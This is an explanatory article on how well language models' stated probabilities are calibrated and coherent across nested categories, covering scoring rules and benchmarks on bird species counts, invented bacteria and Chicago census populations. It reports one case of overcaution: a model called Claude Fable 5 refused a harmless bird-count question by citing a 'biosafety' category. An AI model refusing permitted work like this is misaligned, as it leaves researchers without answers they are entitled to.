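# Calibration of language models' stated beliefs across nested categories, and how to benchmark it

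## Stated probabilities, calibration and coherence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, based on training on a very large body of text. People use these models to answer factual questions, estimate quantities and forecast events. When a model states a probability with its answer, readers can use it to judge how far to rely on the answer. How much they should trust that probability depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match the frequency with which its claims are true. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 80% should turn out to be true.

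Many claims also involve nested categories. The house sparrow, for example, belongs to the genus *Passer*, which is in the family Passeridae, which is in the order Passeriformes. A model that answers questions at several of these levels can contradict itself. Its answers to related questions are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability and arithmetic, whether or not they are true. Anyone can check coherence without knowing the correct answers, but measuring calibration requires ground truth, the reference answers against which a benchmark scores a model.

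### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to prompt it for an answer and a number between 0 and 100%. This stated probability is available for every model, including those whose internal workings a company keeps closed, and it is the kind that ordinary users see.

A token probability is the probability a model computes for a possible next token before it writes one. If an answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve as the model's confidence. Longer answers are harder because the probability of one answer is divided between different strings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by having the model write an answer, showing it the answer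 again with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and taking the probability of "(A)".

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without asking it to state a number. The experimenter asks the same question many times with some randomness in the model's output, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 runs answer Paris, the confidence is 70%. A related method varies the wording of the question. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, had models choose among fixed candidate answers under five phrasings of each fact and averaged the probabilities of the chosen answer. For OPT-6.7b, an older open model, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 15 percentage points to about 2.

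Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models could estimate whether their own answers were correct with reasonable calibration when the prompt included a few worked examples. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pre-trained model's token probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy. The probabilities no longer matched its accuracy closely after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

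Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for why pre-training produces calibrated models. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer to each question in some class, but only 60% of those answers are right. Moving a little probability away from the top answer on all such questions would reduce the error that pre-training minimises, so pre-training should already have made that correction. This argument requires the model's internal state to carry information about its likely answers before it writes the first word. That condition fails with step-by-step reasoning, since the model reaches the answer to a hard sum only at the end. Reinforcement learning removes the training pressure towards calibration, because it rewards preferred answers and does not reward accurate probabilities.

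Their experiments, more than 650 evaluations with 50 samples per question, largely support this. Pre-trained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many of the assistants were overconfident. Pre-trained models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

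It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. In one line of Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration was much worse after preference training (a relative of RLHF) than after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example instructions). *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reported nearly the reverse, with instruction tuning harming calibration and RLHF adding little further harm.

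Stated probabilities initially looked promising. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that assistants of that period, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, often had about half the calibration error when they stated a probability as when the experimenters estimated one from ten samples. Asking for several candidate answers before the probability improved calibration further.

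### Whether the number is a belief

A model's stated probability may depend on how the model is asked, rather than reflect a belief it already holds. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass when a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two. If a single belief lay behind all three formats, questions that rank high in one should rank high in the others. The study's plan required a rank correlation of at least 0.60, but the correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the answer-or-pass choice, and −0.07 between numbers and the answer-or-pass choice.

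The stated probabilities hardly varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90% or above. Under the scoring offered, answering gives a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model that acted on a stated probability of 90% or more would therefore never pass, but the model passed in 26.8% of those cases.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer to a model either as its own earlier reply or as supplied by the user, and asks for its confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that assistant models are significantly more confident when the answer appears as their own.

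Ghosh and colleagues studied models with at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger models behave more consistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) represent a belief as one hidden number between 0 and 1 and test whether it predicts a model's responses to 16 prompts about the same case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments that might come out either way. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a hidden number inferred from all the other responses, but in weak models it had far less.

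*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a stricter test. If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choice, then the choice should add no information about the truth once the probability is known. If the choice does add information, the model acted on something that the stated probability left out. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of this test with their inferred probability in place of the stated one, and found that the choices of capable models typically added little information.

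A model's stated probability can change from one run to the next, even when it guides the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences between the rounds. A benchmark that collects each probability only once therefore records just one of the answers the model could have given.

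### ECE, the Brier score and what separates them

To measure calibration, a benchmark needs to record a confidence for each answer and whether the answer is right. Most benchmarks already record the second. Still, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability scores but no calibration figure.

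The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. The 11 models in the study averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of nine points. ECE also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins, and it has sampling error,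 which benchmark designers have to account for.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score has the advantage of being a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define such a rule as one under which a forecaster can never expect to gain by reporting anything other than its actual belief. If the belief is $b$ and the report is $p$, the expected penalty under the Brier score is $b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$, which is smallest at $p=b$. The absolute difference between report and outcome, $|p-y|$, is not proper, because a forecaster whose belief is 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting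 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

Suppose a model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Calibration* uses this kind of forecaster to distinguish calibration from accuracy. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. But a reader can't use the confidence to decide which answers to double-check, because it is 60% for right and wrong answers alike.

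What this model lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts separates it from calibration. With $\bar y$ for overall accuracy,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_m-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

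The equation is exact when all the answers in a bin share one confidence value. Reliability is squared calibration error. Resolution measures discrimination by how much accuracy varies between bins, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. For the model that always gives 60% confidence, the score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model also has 60% accuracy overall, but it gives 90% confidence on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

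Because the uncertainty term depends on accuracy, ranking models by raw Brier score partly ranks them by accuracy. The Alignment Forum entry describes a second forecaster, who always claims 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time. This forecaster is worse calibrated than the 60% forecaster, with an ECE of 0.09, and discriminates no better. Its Brier score is still better (0.098 against 0.24), entirely because it gets more answers right.

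ECE can mislead on real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.037, about half the 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But verbal confidence also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because the stated probabilities stayed close to the overall accuracy, as with the model that always says 60%.

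Discrimination scores can also mislead. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a confidence score that depends only on the difficulty of the question, not on the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Scores like these can therefore mean only that a model distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

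### Scoring a range around a number

When the answer is a quantity, such as the number of species in a family, a model can state quantiles. Its p10, p50 and p90 are the values that it thinks the true number has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. Coverage is the share of the model's p10 to p90 ranges that contain the true number, and it should be 80%. Coverage alone is easy to game, because a model could reach 80% without knowing anything about the quantities if it gave an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time.

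Quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores each stated value separately. For a quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ and a true value $y$,

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model gives a p10 of 20, a p50 of 30 and a p90 of 50, and the truth is 60.

| Quantile | Stated value | Shortfall | Weight | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
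| p10 | 20 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| p50 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| p90 | 50 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |

The p10 is furthest from the truth but receives the smallest penalty, because a good p10 should be well below the truth most of the time. The p90 is off by only 10, but its penalty is more than twice that of the p10.

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the interval score for a range as a whole. For a central range from $l$ to $u$ that promises coverage of $1-\alpha$, the score is the width plus a penalty for any miss:

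$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

An 80% range has $\alpha = 0.2$, so each unit by which the range misses the truth adds 10 to the score. In the example, the width is 30 and the truth lies 10 above the upper end, so the score is 30 + 100 = 130. (Ten times the sum of the two outer pinball losses, 4 and 9, gives the same figure.) A wider range of 10 to 70 would have scored 60, but it would also score 60 when the truth fell inside both ranges, where the narrower range would score only 30.

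The penalty is set so that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds one point to the loss, but removes ten points if the truth lies beyond it. This lowers the expected loss as long as the chance of the truth lying beyond the upper end exceeds 10%, so the best upper end is the honest p90.

If a model supplies a full distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies. Write $F(x)$ for the stated probability that the number is at most $x$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ for 1 when that turns out to be so and 0 otherwise. Then

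$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

The integrand is the Brier penalty for the yes-or-no question "is the number at most $x$?", and the integral adds it up over every possible $x$. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that CRPS is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest distribution has the best expected score. When the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, show that twice the average pinball loss approximates CRPS when a forecaster supplies many evenly spaced quantiles. The three quantiles in the example give a crude approximation of 2 × (4 + 15 + 9) / 3, or about 18.7.

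Unlike some proper scores, these scores give credit for near misses. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a slightly narrower one with a mean of 80. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the exact outcome, so it favours the forecast with the mean of 60, whose heavier upper tail gives 190 a higher probability. Their quantile-based score favours the forecast with the mean of 80 (87.8 against 103.9, lower being better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. They argue that closeness matters more to someone planning hospital beds.

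### Coherence in nested claims

Every bird in the genus *Passer* is by definition in the family Passeridae. If claim $A$ can be true only when claim $B$ is true, then $P(A) \le P(B)$. A model that gives a bird an 80% chance of being in the genus and a 60% chance of being in the family violates this rule, and we can detect the violation without identifying the bird. A bettor who accepted both figures as odds could also be certain to lose money. For quantities, the expected numbers of species in the genera of a family must sum to the expected number for the family. This rule doesn't extend to percentiles. The p90s of the genera usually sum to more than the p90 of the family, because the numbers for the genera seldom all come out high together.

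A model's stated probabilities can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose a model names the genus and family of ten birds, each time giving 90% for the genus and 95% for the family. These probabilities are coherent because the family, which contains the genus, gets the higher one. If the model gets five genera and six families right, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points on genus and 35 on family.

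A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose another model identifies ten birds and gives each family answer a probability of 60%. It gives its genus answers 80% for the first five birds and 40% for the other five. It gets the genus right for four of the first five and two of the other five, and it gets the family right for only those same six birds. The model is calibrated because its 60% answers are right six times in ten, its 80% answers four times in five, and its 40% answers two times in five. But for each of the first five birds, it incoherently gives the genus a higher probability than the family that contains it.

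A model can be calibrated and incoherent at once because calibration averages over many birds, while coherence compares two answers about the same bird. In this example, the contradiction also reveals a weakness that ECE misses. The model assigns 60% to every family claim, although its genus answers show that it could have distinguished the safe identifications from the doubtful ones. Using the genus probabilities for the family claims too would remove the contradiction and, for these ten birds, lower the Brier score on the family claims from 0.24 to 0.20.

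## Counting species in nested bird groups

Bird classification makes it simple to test accuracy and coherence together, because anyone can look up the number of species in a genus and compare it with the number in its family. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, DanRKAlex (2026) asked six language models 54 questions each about how many species belong to various genera, families and orders of birds. The models answered each question with a p10, a p50 and a p90. The author scored the 324 answers against version 15.2 of the IOC World Bird List, a free online checklist of the world's birds.

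The bird test was the third round of an independent project run by an economist who moved into data science. The project produces small calibration tests, roughly one a week. The first round compared forecasts with the truth, and the second examined whether models widen their ranges when a question becomes more specific. The bird test added a check on whether the answers are consistent with each other.

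DanRKAlex chose birds because models should know the basics of bird classification, but the exact species counts keep changing as taxonomists split and merge species. A well-calibrated model should therefore give narrow ranges for settled groups and wider ones for groups under revision. The test included both kinds of group.

Each question went to the model in a separate session. In a single conversation, a model that had estimated 40 species for a family could keep its answer for a genus in that family below 40, making the two answers consistent even if its underlying beliefs were not. Separate sessions prevent this but add run-to-run noise to the comparison.

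Four of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). A seventh, Claude Fable 5, returned a refusal that cited a "biosafety" category. DanRKAlex considers the filter overzealous, since the question about birds was harmless. Such refusals are a problem for biology benchmarks because they leave no range to score.

### What nesting requires of the answers

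Let $G$ be the number of species in a genus and $F$ the number in the family that contains it. On any one checklist, $G \le F$. Whenever the family has at most $x$ species, the genus does too, so $P(G \le x) \ge P(F \le x)$ for every $x$. Now let $x$ be the family's p90. The family has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than $x$, so the genus has at least that chance as well, and its p90 cannot be higher than $x$. The same argument works at every level $\tau$:

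$$q_\tau(G) \le q_\tau(F)$$

The rule applies only to matching quantiles, such as the genus's p90 and the family's p90. Suppose a model gives 10, 20 and 45 for a genus and 15, 30 and 60 for its family. These answers are coherent even though the genus's p90 (45) is above the family's p50 (30), because a high estimate for a genus can exceed a middling estimate for its family. A p90 of 65 for the genus would be incoherent because it exceeds the family's p90 of 60.

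A benchmark that asks about every genus in a family can also apply the stricter rule from the previous section, that expected counts must add up. This rule holds whether or not the genera's counts are independent, whereas the family's median and p90 depend on how those counts are related. Suppose a family has two genera, and each has 10 species with probability 70% or 20 species with probability 30%, depending on whether a committee accepts some proposed splits. If the two decisions are independent, the family has 20 species with probability 49%, 30 with probability 42% and 40 with probability 9%.

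| | Mean | p10 | p50 | p90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genus A | 13 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Genus B | 13 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sum of the two genera | 26 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Family | 26 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The two medians sum to 20, but the family's median is 30 because there is a 51% chance that at least one genus has the larger count. The p90s sum to 40, but the family's p90 is 30 because the family reaches 40 only if the committee accepts the splits in both genera. If the committee always treated the two genera alike, the family would have 20 species with probability 70% and 40 with probability 30%. Its p50 and p90 would then equal the sums, and its mean would still be 26. An experimenter therefore has to know how the genus counts vary together to check a family's quantiles against those of its genera.

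DanRKAlex tested only the inequality, whereas the experiments on census areas in the next section compare wholes with the sums of their parts. The inequality is easier to satisfy when the groups differ more in size. *Enigmas no longer*, by Catanach, Halley and Pirro, starts from a checklist with 249 species in the hawk and eagle family Accipitridae, 47 of them in the hawk genus *Accipiter*. A model that estimated the family correctly could overestimate the genus fivefold and still pass. The order Accipitriformes has only two living species outside that family, the osprey and the secretarybird, for a total of 251. A model that put the family at 255 and the order at 250 would fail, although both estimates are within 3% of the correct counts.

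The number of violations in a benchmark depends heavily on which pairs it includes. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction (a standard deviation of $\ln 2$ on a logarithmic scale), with independent errors. It would estimate more species in *Accipiter* than in Accipitridae only about 4% of the time, but more in Accipitridae than in Accipitriformes about half the time. A much better model, with a typical error of 10%, would almost never make the first mistake but would still make the second about 48% of the time.

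### How the six models did

DanRKAlex found only two strict violations, both by Claude Haiku 4.5. Most genera are much smaller than their families, so the lack of strict violations by the other five models is weak evidence that they had a coherent picture of bird classification.

In a different error, Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sometimes treated a genus and its family as if they were the same size. DanRKAlex read the models' written reasoning to check that they had confused the two levels, and did not find the same confusion in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8. The inequality cannot detect this error, because two equal counts satisfy it. Equal counts can also be correct, as with the secretarybird, which is the only living species in both its genus and its family.

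The author also judged Sonnet 5 "coherent and right" in 22 of 28 cells of the results, and Opus 4.8 in 19. The posts about the benchmark do not define a cell or explain how close an answer had to be to count as right. A lead of three cells is also too small to rank the models. Even if Sonnet 5 succeeded in every cell where Opus 4.8 did, plus three more, three differences between equally good models would all favour Sonnet 5 by chance one time in eight.

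Sonnet 5 and Opus had the lowest mean absolute errors. Sonnet 5 had the best CRPS on undisputed groups, where it was also much better calibrated than the others. Opus did better on the disputed groups, including *Accipiter*, and had the best CRPS overall. Both measures count errors in species unless the experimenter rescales them, and the posts do not mention any rescaling, so these averages may depend mostly on the largest groups. Overestimating Accipitridae by 10% is an error of 25 species, while doubling the size of a genus of nine is an error of only nine.

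GPT-4o was the best-calibrated model by ECE. DanRKAlex warns that this ranking is misleading, because GPT-4o gave much the same confidence throughout and its accuracy, which also varied little, happened to match. GPT-4o was like the forecaster in the previous section who always gives 60%. More varied confidence did not guarantee good calibration either, since Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

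These results are hard to interpret further because the posts don't define confidence. Sonnet 4.6's confidence values varied, so they can't be the nominal coverage of the p10 to p90 range, which is always 80%. The models may have stated a separate probability, or the author may have calculated one from the ranges. Actual coverage would be easier to interpret, but the posts don't report it.

Coverage would also help address the author's doubt about whether the models understand what p10, p50 and p90 mean. No model gave them in the wrong order, but any three rising numbers would pass that test. If a model's p10 to p90 ranges contained the truth 40% of the time, they would not work as 80% ranges, either because the model misunderstood the request or because it was overconfident.

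DanRKAlex acknowledges that the benchmark is too small to separate the strongest models. According to an estimate made before the run, comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus would require about 1,000 questions, roughly 18 times the 54 asked. After seeing the results, the author estimated that comparing Sonnet 5 with Opus would require over 3,000, but this estimate is uncertain because it relies on a difference measured with only 54 questions. Those 54 answers also carry less information than 54 unrelated ones would, because a model that misunderstands one family may get both the family and its genera wrong.

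### Which checklist supplies the truth

The reversal between Sonnet 5 and Opus depends partly on *Accipiter*, and sources disagree about how many species belong in that genus. Taxonomists have historically placed about 50 hawks in it. They generally want a genus to be monophyletic, meaning it contains all the descendants of a common ancestor and nothing else. In 2024, Catanach and colleagues published a DNA-based family tree of 237 species of hawks, eagles and their relatives. It confirmed that *Accipiter* is not monophyletic, because the harriers, which have their own genus, branch off from within it.

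Taxonomists had two main ways to repair the classification. They could merge the harriers and two smaller genera into *Accipiter*, which would require the fewest name changes, or keep the harriers separate and split *Accipiter*. Catanach and colleagues split it, partly because harriers differ so much from the other hawks in form and way of life. They left six species in *Accipiter*, moved 27 to the genus *Tachyspiza* and distributed the others among further genera. The family kept the same species, so a model could give the correct count for the family and still be wrong by about 40 for the genus.

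Checklists adopted the split of *Accipiter* at different times. The American Birding Association's *Check-list Redux 2025* (2025) reports that the Clements/eBird checklist had made the split the previous autumn. The American Ornithological Society's *66th Supplement to the Check-list of North American Birds publishes today* announced the move of several hawks to *Tachyspiza* and another genus, *Astur*. The number of species left in *Accipiter* still varied between checklists. Lowther, a member of an online birding forum, lists three hawks that the IOC list treated as separate *Accipiter* species and that AviList, a newer joint checklist, merges into another species, which gives nine species under the IOC's treatment and six under AviList's.

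A model that wasn't told which checklist to use could therefore defend an answer of 47, nine or six. The result is that a wide range may reflect an ambiguous question, not ignorance about birds. If $N$ is the number of species and $L$ is the checklist that the questioner has in mind, the variance of the model's belief has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = E[\mathrm{Var}(N \mid L)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[N \mid L])$$

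The term $E[\mathrm{Var}(N \mid L)]$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the question named the checklist, and $\mathrm{Var}(E[N \mid L])$ comes from not knowing which checklist applies. If a model is certain of the correct counts, 47 and nine, but assigns each checklist a probability of one half, its expected count is 28 with a standard deviation of 19, all of it due to the ambiguous question. An experimenter could measure this effect by asking each question with and without the checklist's name and version and comparing the ranges.

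The same ambiguity may explain why Opus did well on disputed groups. The author describes it as better hedged there, and hedging helps when a genus has two plausible sizes. Suppose one model uses only the old classification of *Accipiter* and gives 44, 47 and 50 as its p10, p50 and p90. Another assigns a 60% chance to the old classification and 40% to the new one, so it gives 9, 47 and 47. If the truth is nine, the total pinball loss is 54.6 for the first model and 22.8 for the second. If the truth is 47, the losses are 0.6 and 3.8, so hedging does only slightly worse. However, a model that gave wide ranges because it had little information about hawks could score about as well as the hedged one. The comparison also partly tests how recent a model's training data are, because a model trained only on text from before 2024 could not have learned that the checklists had adopted the change.

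*Accipiter* is an extreme case, but checklists differ on many other birds. Almdale (2025), in *One avian taxonomic list to rule them all*, reports that the four main world checklists ranged from 10,175 to 11,126 species in 2019. Gill, Donsker and Rasmussen (2024), in *IOC World Bird List*, attribute such differences to slightly different goals and taxonomic philosophies. According to AviList, the lists also differed because their committees sometimes took up the same question in different years and could reach different conclusions even from the same evidence.

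One of these judgments concerns the red-chested goshawk of Africa, which Catanach and colleagues count as one of three species in the genus *Aerospiza*. The IOC World Bird List's *Species Updates* merge it with the African goshawk because the two overlap in appearance and have similar calls and behaviour, although their DNA differs. That leaves the genus with two species. One such decision changes the species count of a small genus by a third but hardly affects that of an order with hundreds of species, so ambiguity is likely to be most serious for the smallest groups.

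The totals have since moved closer together. eBird (2024) reported 11,145 species, and the IOC World Bird List's *Updates* give 11,250 for version 15.1. The unified list has 11,131, and AviList (2025) reports that its compilers resolved more than 1,000 disagreements about species to produce it. Differences between lists can't explain a large error on a family whose classification is settled, but they can explain small errors and some of the width of a model's ranges. Repeating the benchmark would require a new reference list, because version 15.2 is the last edition of the IOC list. Its editors now work on AviList, which is due to be revised every year, so the question would still have to name a version.

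Extinct species add another ambiguity. DanRKAlex found that the weaker models tended to undercount species in some groups for which the IOC list includes extinct species. To check whether the models were leaving these species out, DanRKAlex used the same wording to ask for the size of an entirely extinct group, and the answer was not zero. This suggests that the models can count extinct species as recognised ones, but it does not show that they do so in groups with living members, because an entirely extinct group has nothing else to count. The IOC World Bird List has itself reported species totals in different ways, with separate figures for living species (11,032) and extinct ones (162) for version 14.1 but a combined figure of 11,276 for version 14.2.

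### Real and invented bacteria

Experimenters can avoid disputes over the true count by asking about organisms that do not exist. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues invented 200 names for bacteria and asked 57 models how much they knew about each. The names came in four sets of 50 that varied in how believable they were. One set combined English words, as in "Blue Apple", and another combined Latin words. The third attached an invented species name to a real genus, as in *Escherichia phantasmus*, and the fourth attached a real species name to an invented genus.

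The models rated their knowledge as limited, intermediate or extensive, and two of the three prompts also let them answer that they had no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge of an invented organism in at most 0.5% of cases, and the weakest did so in about 65%. The ground truth is much firmer here than for *Accipiter*, because no checklist includes the invented names, so any claim to detailed knowledge is wrong.

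Models got three points for declining to answer or reporting no information, two for reporting limited knowledge, one for intermediate and none for extensive. A model that gave a three-point response for every organism would therefore get a perfect score. Münch and colleagues balanced this with a second test on thousands of real bacteria, comparing each model's rating of its own knowledge with the number of Google results for the species. A model did well if its ratings were higher for familiar species than for obscure ones.

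Neither test measures calibration in the sense used for the birds, because a rating of "extensive" does not imply any particular frequency of correct answers. The test on real species also uses web results as a proxy for knowledge. It compares them only with the model's rating of its own knowledge, so a model could match them closely and still be wrong about the bacteria.

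## Population estimates for nested census areas

The bird benchmark tested only whether the estimate for a genus was no larger than the estimate for its family, and even poor estimates usually satisfy that rule. Populations allow a stricter test, because the populations of an area's parts must add up to the population of the whole. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked language models for the populations of census areas in Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, and checked whether the answers added up.

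The US Census Bureau divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups. The Census Bureau's *Census Tracts for the 2020 Census* (2018) sets a range of 1,200 to 8,000 people for a tract, with an optimum of 4,000. The Census Bureau's *Block Groups for the 2020 Census* (2018) sets a range of 600 to 3,000 for a block group. A block group must not cross a tract boundary, and the block groups must cover the whole tract, so every resident of a tract lives in exactly one of its block groups. If $y_p$ is the population of tract $p$ and $C(p)$ is the set of its block groups, then

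$$y_p = \sum_{c \in C(p)} y_c$$

The size of the hawk genus *Accipiter* depends on the checklist, but this rule holds whatever the true populations are.

### Coherence error and the noise floor

Shah and colleagues asked about each area in a separate call, as DanRKAlex did with the birds. Let $\hat y_p$ be a model's estimate for the tract and $S_p$ the sum of its estimates for the block groups. The coherence error is the gap between them relative to the tract estimate:

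$$\mathrm{CE}(p) = \frac{|S_p - \hat y_p|}{\hat y_p}$$

Coherence error can't detect a mistake that affects a tract and its block groups equally. For Census Tract 6609, on Chicago's South Side, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol estimated 3,218 residents. Its estimates for the three block groups were 1,050, 1,057 and 1,247, which sum to 3,354, so the coherence error is 136/3,218, or 4.2%. But both totals are far below the census figure of 5,631. xAI's grok-4.7 estimated 5,821 for the same tract, within 4% of the census figure, but its block group estimates summed to only 4,446, a coherence error of 24%.

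Some coherence error comes from randomness in the answers. When either model answered the same question twice, its two population estimates typically differed by 12 to 14%. This happened even with grok-4.7 at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. A model whose underlying estimates added up perfectly would therefore still show some coherence error on the test.

To find out how badly it would fail, Shah and colleagues simulated such a model. They adjusted each model's averaged answers so that every tract equalled the sum of its block groups, then added random deviations drawn from the differences between that model's own runs. They averaged these noisy answers over as many runs as the real experiment had used and recorded the median coherence error. They repeated this 1,000 times. With three runs, they multiplied the observed deviations by $\sqrt{3/2}$, or about 1.22, because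 three answers lie closer to their own average than to the average of many answers.

The simulated coherent models had a median coherence error of about 5 to 6% across the three noise models. For a single run, the noise floor was roughly twice as high, at 8 to 11%. Moderate incoherence would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise in a benchmark that runs each question only once.

### Thirty tracts, then three hundred

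The first study covered 30 tracts, six from each fifth of the county's income distribution, and their 89 block groups. Each prompt gave the area's type, census code and land area, a short description, and the coordinates of a point inside it. The models had to estimate the population and median household income published in the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau sample survey. Shah and colleagues tested nine settings, each a model at a given level of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers).

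| Setting | Median coherence error | Noise floor | Median tract error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol, low effort | 12.0% | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| gpt-6.1-sol, medium effort | 12.6% | 4.7% | 19.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol, high effort | 13.4% | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| gpt-6-luna, no reasoning | 16.2% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| gpt-6-luna, low effort | 17.2% | 6.7% | 22.3% |
| gpt-5.4, no reasoning | 15.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| gpt-4.1 | 21.4% | 7.7% | 25.4% |
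| grok-4.7, low effort | 12.6% | 5.2% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 18.4% | 3.4% | 23.1% |

The observed error exceeded the noise floor in every setting. For gpt-6.1-sol and grok-4.7 at low effort, none of the 1,000 simulations reached the observed error under any noise model. More reasoning made gpt-6.1-sol's answers more repeatable but not more coherent. The typical difference between two runs on a tract fell from 12.0% to 8.5%. With only 30 tracts, the study could have missed a modest improvement, since the 95% interval for the 12.0% figure runs from 5.6% to 21.6%.

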